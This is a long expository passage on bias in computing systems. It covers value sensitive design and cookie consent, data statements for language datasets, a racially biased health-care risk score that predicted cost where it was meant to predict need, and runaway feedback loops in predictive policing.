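Technical and empirical work can both involve testing a system, but technical work studies the system itself, while empirical work studies the people who use it. Counting the flights that fit on Sabre's first screen is technical, and finding out how often travel agents looked at the second screen is empirical. Designers can begin with any of the three kinds of work and are supposed to go back and forth between them.

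Conceptual work includes listing the system's stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are all the other people it affects. With Sabre, travel agents were direct stakeholders and travellers, who usually didn't see the screen, were indirect ones. Designers of medical records systems have often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders. Almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder of a large system, so Friedman and colleagues advise designers to prioritise people it affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

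The method is based on a view of technology close to the 1996 paper's. Friedman and colleagues hold that a design makes some uses easier and others harder, but that the outcome also depends on what people want to do with it. For example, a screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it doesn't work as a pillow.

### Consent to cookies

An early project on web browsers used all three kinds of investigation. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59 per cent of websites that collected identifying information did so without telling visitors or asking for their consent. In a poll the same year, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

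Friedman and her collaborators began with the conceptual question of what would count as informed consent online. They settled on five criteria, drawing on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects.

1. **Disclosure:** the user gets accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
2. **Comprehension:** the user understands it correctly.
3. **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the choice.
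4. **Competence:** the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent.
5. **Agreement:** the user has a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

The first technical investigation applied these criteria to five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. Both browsers had improved, for example by making cookies more visible, but in 1999 they still did not explain what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users had to refuse third-party cookies one at a time. Both browsers still accepted all cookies by default, so a novice could consent to hundreds without knowing they existed.

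In a second technical investigation, the team redesigned the Mozilla browser. A sidebar now listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and others in green. Clicking an entry showed information about that cookie and let the user manage it.

The empirical part consisted of tests during development, which led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. If a browser asks too often about trivial cookies, people may have stopped paying attention by the time an important one arrives, or they may accept or refuse everything without thinking. A definition drawn only from research ethics had not covered this problem, because volunteers in medical trials don't have to give consent many times a day.

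The 1996 paper was mostly conceptual and technical work in this sense, and an empirical investigation can correct such work. For example, the paper showed that hospitals had a real advantage in the medical match, but Roth and Peranson reran the match on the actual lists and found that this affected few applicants.

### Which values count, and who decides?

In Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman says engineers often object that they are not moral philosophers and ask how they are supposed to know right from wrong. Some philosophers think the method leaves engineers without an answer. Anders Albrechtslund pointed out in 2007 that it does not commit designers to any ethical theory, so in principle they could use it to serve Nazi values. Noëmi Manders-Huits complained in 2011 that it gives designers no way to tell genuine moral values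 from the preferences and whims of the people they consult.

Friedman and Kahn had given a partial reply in 2003. They distinguished obligations that designers must attend to, such as not deceiving people intentionally, from qualities that are good but optional, such as friendliness. Other researchers have chosen an ethical theory to suit their project. For health care robots, for instance, Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics, which emphasises relationships and responsibilities.

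Choosing a theory makes a designer's assumptions visible, but the designer still decides which theory to use. In the medical match, interviews with students and hospitals would have shown that each side wanted its own first choices, but they would not have settled whose choices should count for more. The word "unreasonable" leaves the same question open in the 1996 definition of bias, and value sensitive design inherited this problem.

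Researchers also disagree about whether people everywhere share certain values. Friedman and colleagues say that some values are universal, although cultures express them differently. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, have conventions that secure some privacy without separate rooms. Borning co-wrote that statement, but in 2012 he and Michael Muller argued that belief in universal values has sometimes led one group to impose its own on others, and that the method should take no position on whether such values exist. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues worried that researchers who arrive with a ready-made list of values will overlook those that people actually hold.

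The worry about lists seems more serious. The browser team only had to show that informed consent mattered to the browser's users, not that every culture values it. But designers who take their own values for granted can produce the emergent bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum described, as when a competitive mathematics game is used by pupils whose culture prizes cooperation. Friedman and colleagues reply that they offer their list as a set of suggestions and do not claim it is complete, but that helps only if designers then ask people what is missing.

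### Can designers foresee how people will use a system?

Value sensitive design starts before a system exists, so it depends on predictions. Friedman's group uses "value scenarios", short stories about what might happen if a technology came into wide use, including what might go wrong. The group also tries to make systems easy to change. UrbanSim, for example, simulates the growth of cities so that residents and planners can compare policies. It consists of separate models that developers can replace. If residents care about being able to walk to the shops, the developers can add a model of walking, though this requires a much finer map than a model of car traffic does.

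Fahri Yetim objected in 2011 that UrbanSim gave its users no means of raising new concerns, although its developers could respond to them. Yetim recommended building a channel for this into the system. This would also help with emergent bias, since the people who notice it first often cannot change the program. It would do less for indirect stakeholders, who may not know that the system exists.

### Do products get better?

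There is little evidence that the method improves products. In the most direct comparison I know of, from 2009, Janet Davis compared two tools that help colleagues share knowledge. BlueReach's designers did not use value sensitive design. They treated reputation as an incentive, since people who give useful answers look good. Only after a disappointing launch did its researchers discover that people might also look foolish for asking a silly question. CodeCOOP's designers, who did use the method, considered this concern from the start and dealt with it before building the tool. Its launch apparently went well.

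The example shows how asking questions early can prevent problems later, but two tools can differ in many other ways, and Davis had trained at Friedman's laboratory. In a stronger test, researchers would give similar teams the same task, train only some of them in the method, and have outsiders judge the results.

Even a good method may fail if the system's owner doesn't want the result. Friedman and colleagues admit that moral values can conflict with profit and power. They suggest that designers can still help by producing an alternative design, which makes it harder to claim that the original was the only reasonable option. American Airlines would have learned nothing from a stakeholder analysis of Sabre, because it already knew whom the display favoured. But a working display without the bias might have helped the airline's rivals and the regulators.

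The second edition of the book, Friedman and Hendry (2026), came out in April 2026 with about 500 pages, 40 per cent of them new. The bookseller Adlibris (2026) lists five new methods, which bring the total to 22, and eight practical studios for classrooms and professional training. The edition also has a new explanation of the three investigations, based on robots in health care. These additions should make the method easier to teach and apply, but that wouldn't show that it works. Bias in computing, the subject of the 1996 paper, is now one of the book's 13 areas of application. One of the new methods, the data statement, applies the three kinds of bias directly to learned systems.

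### What a data statement records

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and Friedman proposed that anyone who publishes a collection of language data, or a system trained on one, should describe whose language it contains. In two surveys of conference papers, between 33 and 81 per cent did not even name the language they studied, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English.

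The full statement has nine parts, and a summary of 60 to 100 words goes into papers that use the data. Bender and Friedman wrote a sample statement for a set of about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. The table lists the sample statement's main entries.

| Part | What the statement records about the tweets |
|---|---|
| Reasons for selection | The researchers searched for contentious terms, starting with suggestions from feminist Facebook groups |
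| Language variety | English, including at least Australian and American |
| Speakers | More than 1,500 accounts; most of the authors are probably white; no direct information on gender or social class |
| Annotators | 1,065 online workers, known only by country, and 16 experts with a background in feminism, 12 of them native speakers of Danish |
| Situation | Informal posts from 2013 to 2015, about 23 per cent of them reactions to one Australian television show |
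| Content | The racist tweets are mostly about Islam; many of the sexist ones are about the television show |

(The remaining parts cover recording quality, earlier datasets that the collection draws on, and anything else of relevance.)

These entries show that the tweets are a poor basis for detecting hate speech against Jews or in Nigerian English. For systems whose limits depend on their data, a data statement is a more detailed version of the opening-screen warning that the 1996 paper recommended.

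Bender and Friedman estimate that a statement takes two or three hours to write once the information has been collected. Collecting it can take much longer. Details about a small group of speakers may also reveal who they are. For text from the web, the information may not exist. A company that trains a language model on billions of web pages can describe how it chose them, but it can't ask the people who wrote them their age or native language.

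### Three kinds of bias in language technology

Bender and Friedman adopt the 1996 definition of bias and its three kinds. They call a bias preexisting if it comes from the people whose language a system learns from. Their example is a program that scored restaurant reviews by how favourable they were. It gave reviews of Mexican restaurants lower scores than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. The program used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. On the web, "Mexican" often appears near negative words, so the word itself lowered a review's score.

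According to Bender and Friedman, knowing that the vectors came from general web text was key to working out what had gone wrong. It also suggested repairs, such as training the vectors on different text or removing the association. The developer could make either repair without changing the society the prejudice came from, because a program that scores restaurants does not need to reproduce what people on the web write about Mexicans. The developers of the British nationality program had no such freedom, since their program had to match the Act. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* argues that people have a duty to address the social origins of such biases as well as to counter them in software.

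Bender and Friedman also cite research showing that learned systems can amplify the biases in their data. They mention this alongside preexisting bias, but only part of the result fits that category. If a system associates cooking with women more strongly than its training data does, the association comes from the data, but something in the training has strengthened it. That strengthening looks like technical bias, and better data alone might not remove it.

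In their account, emergent bias arises when people use a system in a context it wasn't designed for. They classify poor performance for certain speakers as emergent bias. Speech recognisers, and programs that label words as nouns or verbs, work better for people who resemble the speakers in the training data.

One of their value scenarios shows how this could happen. An American university hospital builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from local tweets, and it works well. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the system to use with local tweets. The system then misses local trends and leads doctors to order unnecessary tests. The developers eventually find that a third-party component for recognising English had been trained only on carefully edited British and American text. It classified most of the relevant tweets from Abuja as "not English" and discarded them. With a data statement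 for that component, the hospital's staff could have asked for a replacement before using the system.

"Emergent" suits this story because the system was moved to a new population. It suits many real cases less well. If a company sells a speech recogniser to the general public but trains it on a narrow group of speakers, everyone else has trouble with it from the first day. Nothing has changed since the design except that the product is on sale. One could call the bias technical, because the developers used the recordings that were easiest to get, or preexisting, because earlier institutions had recorded some people far more than others. (Some rival classifications give unrepresentative data a category of its own.)

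The repair is much the same under any of these labels. Someone should collect speech from the missing groups or warn buyers that the product doesn't work for them. The label matters more for deciding who should act. In the Abuja story, both hospitals had a reason to check whether the system suited its new users. The speech recogniser company chose its own customers and data, so the responsibility is its alone.

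Bender and Friedman discuss technical bias only briefly in the 2018 paper. They define it and give the order in which an algorithm processes data as an example, but say that data statements are best suited to the other two kinds of bias.

### Revisions and uptake

In May 2020, 38 researchers and developers from 16 countries spent three days online trying to write data statements for 29 datasets. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) revises the scheme using the results and a comparison with a similar format, datasheets for datasets. The new version has 15 parts, including limitations and ethical review.

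The revision also made it clearer where technical bias belongs. The original section on recording quality was about microphones and cameras, but participants also used it for other faults, such as errors by software that reads scanned pages, or posts that a website failed to deliver. The section now covers all of these. A dataset might contain fewer posts from some group because its members write less online or because the collecting software missed them, and better software would help only with the second problem.

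Some participants wanted to generate data statements automatically. McMillan-Major and colleagues advise against this because they believe writing a statement by hand makes people think about their data. They have also been cautious about making the statements compulsory. In another scenario from 2018, a professional association requires them and rejects papers with missing or inadequate statements before review. As a result, the number of papers from under-represented regions promptly falls.

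In 2021 and 2022 the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommended that authors document their data with datasheets, data statements or data nutrition labels. Datasheets seem to be the most popular of the three, with more than 1,000 citations by the time of the 2024 paper. The recommendation shows that researchers accept the general idea of documenting data, but not how many of them write data statements.

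It is unknown whether the statements reduce bias, and McMillan-Major and colleagues list this as an open question. The closest evidence they cite is a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, which found that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in training data, though engineers must still fix the problems they notice. The revision also drew mainly on people who create datasets. McMillan-Major and colleagues say future work should include people who choose and use the resulting systems, and people who don't use them but are affected by their decisions.

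## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of need

A data statement can warn people that a system learned from the wrong population. It helps less when the data are accurate and cover the right people but the developers chose the wrong label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Companies usually keep a score's inputs, predictions and label secret, but the researchers had all three, so they could trace the bias to its source as well as measure it.

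### Equal scores, unequal illness

Care-management programs give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the people who will benefit most. Hospitals can't observe that benefit in advance, because it depends on how each patient would do with and without the program. They assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most and use a score to find them. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year in the United States.

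The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

If the score had measured need equally well for Black and white patients, those with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

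Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated what would happen without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Because the simulation used how ill the patients turned out to be, this increase shows how large the gap was, but not what a better score could achieve.

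### How an accurate prediction went wrong

Race was not an input. The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who checked the score only against the costs it was trained to predict would have found little wrong with it.

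Predicting cost was a problem because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference, since everyone was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including discrimination by doctors, mistrust of the health system, poor transport, and jobs or child care that leave no time for appointments. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study does not show how much each cause contributed.

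An invented example shows how the bias arises. Ruth is white and Denise is Black, and each has four chronic conditions. Ruth lives near a clinic and sees a specialist for each condition. Denise lives far from one and can't easily take time off work, so she misses many appointments.

| | Ruth | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Yearly cost per condition | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Next year's cost, predicted correctly | $12,000 | $8,000 |
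| Selected if predicted cost is at least $11,000 | Yes | No |
| Selected if predicted conditions are at least 4 | Yes | Yes |

The model can give Denise a lower score without using her race, because her claims from last year show few specialist visits and low spending, and it correctly predicts that her spending will stay low. Denise would need six conditions to reach Ruth's score of $12,000, so among patients with equal scores, those who face difficulties like Denise's are sicker.

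The model in this example is a statistically unbiased predictor of cost. It becomes biased in the 1996 sense when a hospital uses it to decide who gets a nurse, because Denise loses her place as a result of having received too little care in the past.

### Trying the three kinds

Unequal access to care existed before the score and would exist without it, so the bias looks preexisting. Making access equal would address the bias and be worth doing anyway, but a software company can't do that. Nor could the company have fixed the bias by removing race from the inputs, which already excluded it, or by correcting the cost records, which were not wrong. More data on Black patients would at best have made the cost predictions more accurate, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that accurate cost predictions are necessarily biased as predictions of health.

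The choice of label fits technical bias, specifically the subtype that covers turning human constructs into something a computer can handle. Need is hard to define and nobody records it directly, whereas every insurance claim includes a price. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) similarly describes developers as replacing how much a patient would benefit, which they couldn't observe, with the cost of care, which they could. A cost label names no group but still favours one, as the airlines' preference for single-carrier connections did. On this reading, the way to address the bias is to change the label.

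The bias could also be called emergent. Optum, which sold the score, told NBC News for its report *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm* that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". If so, hospitals used a model built for one task to do another, and the remedy would be to stop using it that way or to add a prominent warning. But Obermeyer and colleagues say the score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could manage them. If that was the goal, the cost label was wrong for the task from the start, and the bias did not come from a later change in use.

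The bias required both unequal access to care and the choice of cost as the label. If Denise had the same access to care as Ruth, a cost label would treat them alike, and if the model predicted illness, Denise's missed appointments would matter much less. Asking which cause the developer could remove is therefore more useful than looking for a single source. Classifying the bias as technical correctly points to the label, but only when the subtype is included, since "technical bias" alone could equally refer to a small screen or a faulty random number generator. The preexisting cause still matters when choosing a new label, because a developer who doesn't know that Black patients receive less care may pick another measure with the same fault.

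### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the repair by training three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The three labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
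|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for a smaller share of the hospital's total spending but almost as large a share of its avoidable costs, which are more relevant to a hospital trying to save money because these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises. Predicting avoidable costs also selected many more Black patients than predicting total costs did, so how bad a cost label is depends on which costs the developers count.

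The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. But the result comes from records, and it doesn't show that more Black patients got into a program or became healthier. When the study came out, the improved score was still a plan for a future version of the product.

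Relying on doctors to correct the score would have been much less effective. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, about the same as the 18.3 per cent the researchers got by choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

A label based on health can also be unfair. Doctors can record only the conditions they find, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have several undiagnosed ones. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. When the researchers also counted cases revealed by blood tests, they found that the model had underestimated the risk for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Denise's doctors have missed two of her conditions, a model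 trained on diagnoses may also rank her too low.

### Later studies of risk scores

The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, asking it to prove that the score was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In 2020 Milliman, which sells competing scores, tested two of its own Medicare models that rely on diagnoses and found no racial bias by the study's definition. The test suggests that the problem is not universal, but Milliman had an interest in the result.

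Researchers now consider it standard to check the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers hospital readmission models, includes a check of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Obermeyer and colleagues also wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. In a passage quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), they report that bias from aiming an algorithm at the wrong target is far more common than the other category of bias they describe.

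Sometimes a better label isn't available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the care-management case and trained simple and complex models to predict cost. It then tested how well they found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and concluded that leaving out some inputs can make a score both more accurate and fairer. Extra inputs normally help a model predict its label, in this case cost, but an input such as distance from a specialist may be much more closely related to what a patient will spend than to how ill they are.

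In other cases cost is the right thing to predict. Medicare adjusts what it pays private health plans by estimating how much their members will need to spend, so a count of illnesses couldn't replace the dollar figure. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a method that still predicts spending but sets fairer targets for minority groups.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 paper, proposes a way to find a bad label. Its method needed only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. Among high-risk patients, it detected a racial difference when the label was cost but not when the label was chronic conditions. A hospital could run a test of that size before buying a risk score.

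Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They converted the cost score into a prediction of illness and found no detectable error on average, but the score underestimated illness in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, which accounts for part of the racial gap, but a gap remained between Black and white patients within that third. Better predictions for very ill people of any race would reduce the first part of the gap, while reducing the second would require a different label. Comparing the average errors for all Black and all white patients could not have separated the two parts. Because the synthetic data imitate the original hospital's records, the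 audit adds detail about that case but is not independent evidence that other hospitals have the same problem.

### Rules that look at the inputs

A US regulation bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support care decisions. Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that risk discriminating and to reduce that risk, as HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains. A court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

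The duty to identify risky tools covers only those with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Optum's score left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it, though for reasons unrelated to the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The duty would not cover a score with none of these inputs, however bad its label, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The Office for Civil Rights advises hospitals to ask vendors about inputs. It also suggests auditing tools in use, which could expose a bad label if the auditors compared scores with patients' health and not just their costs.

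From January 2025, another federal rule required certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, training data, known limits and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A hospital could have used that information to ask why a tool for finding sick people was trained on billing data. In October 2026 ONC, the office that oversees the certification, dropped the requirement in a new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The new rule takes effect in late December, except for some amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

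## Predictive policing and feedback loops

A place-based predictive policing system directs officers to certain areas and is then trained on what they record there. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later receives. The health-care risk score, by contrast, had little influence on the insurance claims it was trained on. Feedback loops are a hard case for the category of emergent bias, which Friedman and Nissenbaum tied to new knowledge, new users or different values.

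### From crime records to patrols

The best-studied system is PredPol, which almost sixty US cities used by 2015, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. It divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and estimates a crime rate for each one on every shift:

rate = μ + the sum, over past incidents in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here μ is the square's long-run background rate. Each incident temporarily raises the estimate. θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how fast it fades. The formula comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past incidents. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, the map for each shift showed the 24 highest-scoring squares in each district, and officers patrolled them between calls.

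The incidents enter the record mainly when residents report them or officers discover them on patrol. A burglary usually enters the record because the victim calls, wherever the police are, while drug possession often enters it because an officer was there to notice. Among all crimes that reach the police, victims and witnesses report about 80 per cent and officers at the scene about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The comparison with earthquakes fails for discovered crimes because officers discover crimes only where they patrol. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

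### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they combined a synthetic population, which matched the city's demographics, with a national health survey on drug use. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was about equally common among racial groups. In the police records, however, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

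Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

That result shows the algorithm reproducing a skewed record without any feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra incidents to the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

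PredPol replied that it left out drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair defence of the product, but in making it PredPol also conceded that the choice of crimes matters. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that the researchers chose drug crime because an independent measure of it existed. Another objection was that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, and that the second simulation doesn't depend on the estimates of where drug users live.

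### Two districts and one officer

A simulation can't show whether the loop comes from Oakland's data or from the method itself. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, therefore analysed a much simpler case. In its basic form it has four assumptions:

- Each day one officer visits district A or district B, with a probability equal to that district's share of all recorded incidents.
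- The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
- Only incidents that the officer finds enter the record, so the other district adds nothing that day.
- Patrols do not change the amount of crime.

Mathematicians call this an urn model. The urn represents the record and holds balls of two colours. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the officer goes, and each incident the officer finds there adds another ball of that colour.

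Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the record starts with one incident in each. The table shows one possible sequence for the first few incidents the officer finds. It omits days when the officer finds nothing, since they don't change the record.

| What the officer finds | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
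| An incident in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| An incident in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| An incident in B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| An incident in A | 4 | 2 | 67% |

Nothing pulls the record back towards an even split. When it stands at 3 to 1 in A's favour, the next incident has a three-quarters chance of being in A, raising A's share to 4/5, and a one-quarter chance of being in B, lowering it to 3/5. A's average share after the next incident is therefore 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as its present share. The same is true of any other record. As the record grows, each incident changes the shares less, so the split eventually settles, but at a level unrelated to crime.

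Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to describe how the split of patrols between districts A and B settles. If the record starts with a incidents in A and b in B, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from the beta distribution with parameters a and b. When both are 1, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. When the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, A's long-run share has about a 95 per cent chance of being between 50 and 70 per cent. Early chance therefore decides the outcome when the starting record is short. When it is long, the districts keep roughly the shares they started with, so a district that police once watched too closely goes on getting too many patrols.

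### When one district has slightly more crime

Now suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. If x is B's share of patrols, the chance that the next recorded incident is in B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

The odds that the next incident is in B are always 1.1 times the odds that the officer goes there.

| Share of patrols going to B | Chance that the next recorded incident is in B |
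|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4 per cent. If patrols start out even, the chance that the first new incident is in B equals that share. But the record then shifts towards B, B gets more patrols, and the factor of 1.1 applies again to the new odds. The chance in the right-hand column exceeds the share in the left-hand one at every point short of 100 per cent, so B's share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit all patrols go to B.

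Getting close to the limit can take a very long time. On the average path, A's record grows as the 10/11 power of B's. If both start with 100 incidents, B's record has to grow about 86-fold before B gets 60 per cent of patrols, and about 31-billion-fold, which is impossible in practice, before B gets 90 per cent.

The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old incidents drop out of the record, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 true incidents a day. Each recorded incident had a 1 per cent chance of being dropped every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the first area, although a split proportional to crime would have sent it 56.7 per cent of them.

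### What residents' reports change

Real systems also use incidents that residents report, which enter the record no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the runaway feedback but don't remove it, and their formula implies that the effect can be large. If discovered and reported incidents count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, B's long-run share in the example is 53.6 per cent instead of 100. For the two Oakland areas, the first area's share is about 60 per cent, roughly three points too high. But in simulations of PredPol itself, Ensign and colleagues still found signs of runaway feedback when many incidents came from residents.

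The assumption that residents report crime at its true rate is also doubtful. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá with reporting rates that varied by district. According to a summary by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. This error does not depend on patrols or a feedback loop. It leads to under-policing rather than over-policing, so people who have stopped calling the police get less protection.

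### Throwing away some of the record

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction that discards discovered incidents more often in places that get more patrols. Suppose the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on 10 per cent. If crime rates are equal, the officer will find nine times as many incidents in A. The correction discards 90 per cent of the incidents found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B. A then adds to the record at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times its crime rate, and B at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times its crime rate. Because the two multipliers are equal, any difference in new entries between A and B reflects only a difference in their crime rates.

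Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people whom they were more likely to sample. The correction needs no access to the forecasting program, since it only filters the program's input. In the simulations, the urn approached the true crime ratio and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it. But the filter discards data, and in the example it keeps only 18 per cent of discovered incidents.

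The correction also requires every district to have a known chance of being patrolled, greater than zero. In the simulations, the officer's destination was always partly random. A system that sends patrols only to the 24 highest-scoring squares gives the other squares no chance, and a filter cannot recover incidents that nobody observed.

The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in A than in B, the corrected record will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption. They also aim to give each district a share of police equal to its share of crime. People who consider heavy patrolling harmful might reject that goal even if the crime figures were perfect.

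### Is the loop emergent bias?

In the example with equal crime rates, most patrols may by chance end up going to A permanently. If patrols lead to stops and arrests, people in A are then more likely to be stopped or arrested than people in B who behave the same way. This difference is systematic and hard to justify, so it meets the 1996 definition of bias.

The bias appears only in use, which suggests that it is emergent. It isn't preexisting, because the record started even and nobody favoured either district. But Friedman and Nissenbaum attribute emergent bias to a mismatch between a system's design and a changed context, and here the context hasn't changed. The same officers use the system in the same districts, for its intended purpose, with the same values and no new discoveries. The 1996 remedies also fit badly. A warning against unsuitable uses would not apply, and updating the system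 with fresh data drives the loop.

Classifying the problem as technical bias points more directly to the repair. From the start, the program's design mistakenly treats the record as if officers had looked equally hard everywhere. Ensign and colleagues could derive the consequences on paper, before any officer went on patrol. If the record starts at 60 to 40 because of past over-policing, it also contains a preexisting bias, which the loop preserves. Correcting the old record would then help, but unless the way new incidents enter it also changes, chance or a small difference in crime could distort it again.

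Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, keep the three names but reinterpret two of them. They treat technical bias as a problem of epistemology, meaning how a system's makers represent what they know and justify relying on it. They find four sources of it in machine learning:

- **Measurement:** how developers turn things into data, such as replacing a five-star rating with a "like".
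- **Modelling:** which features and what type of model they choose, and what these leave out.
- **Label:** which recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters, such as arrests for crimes.
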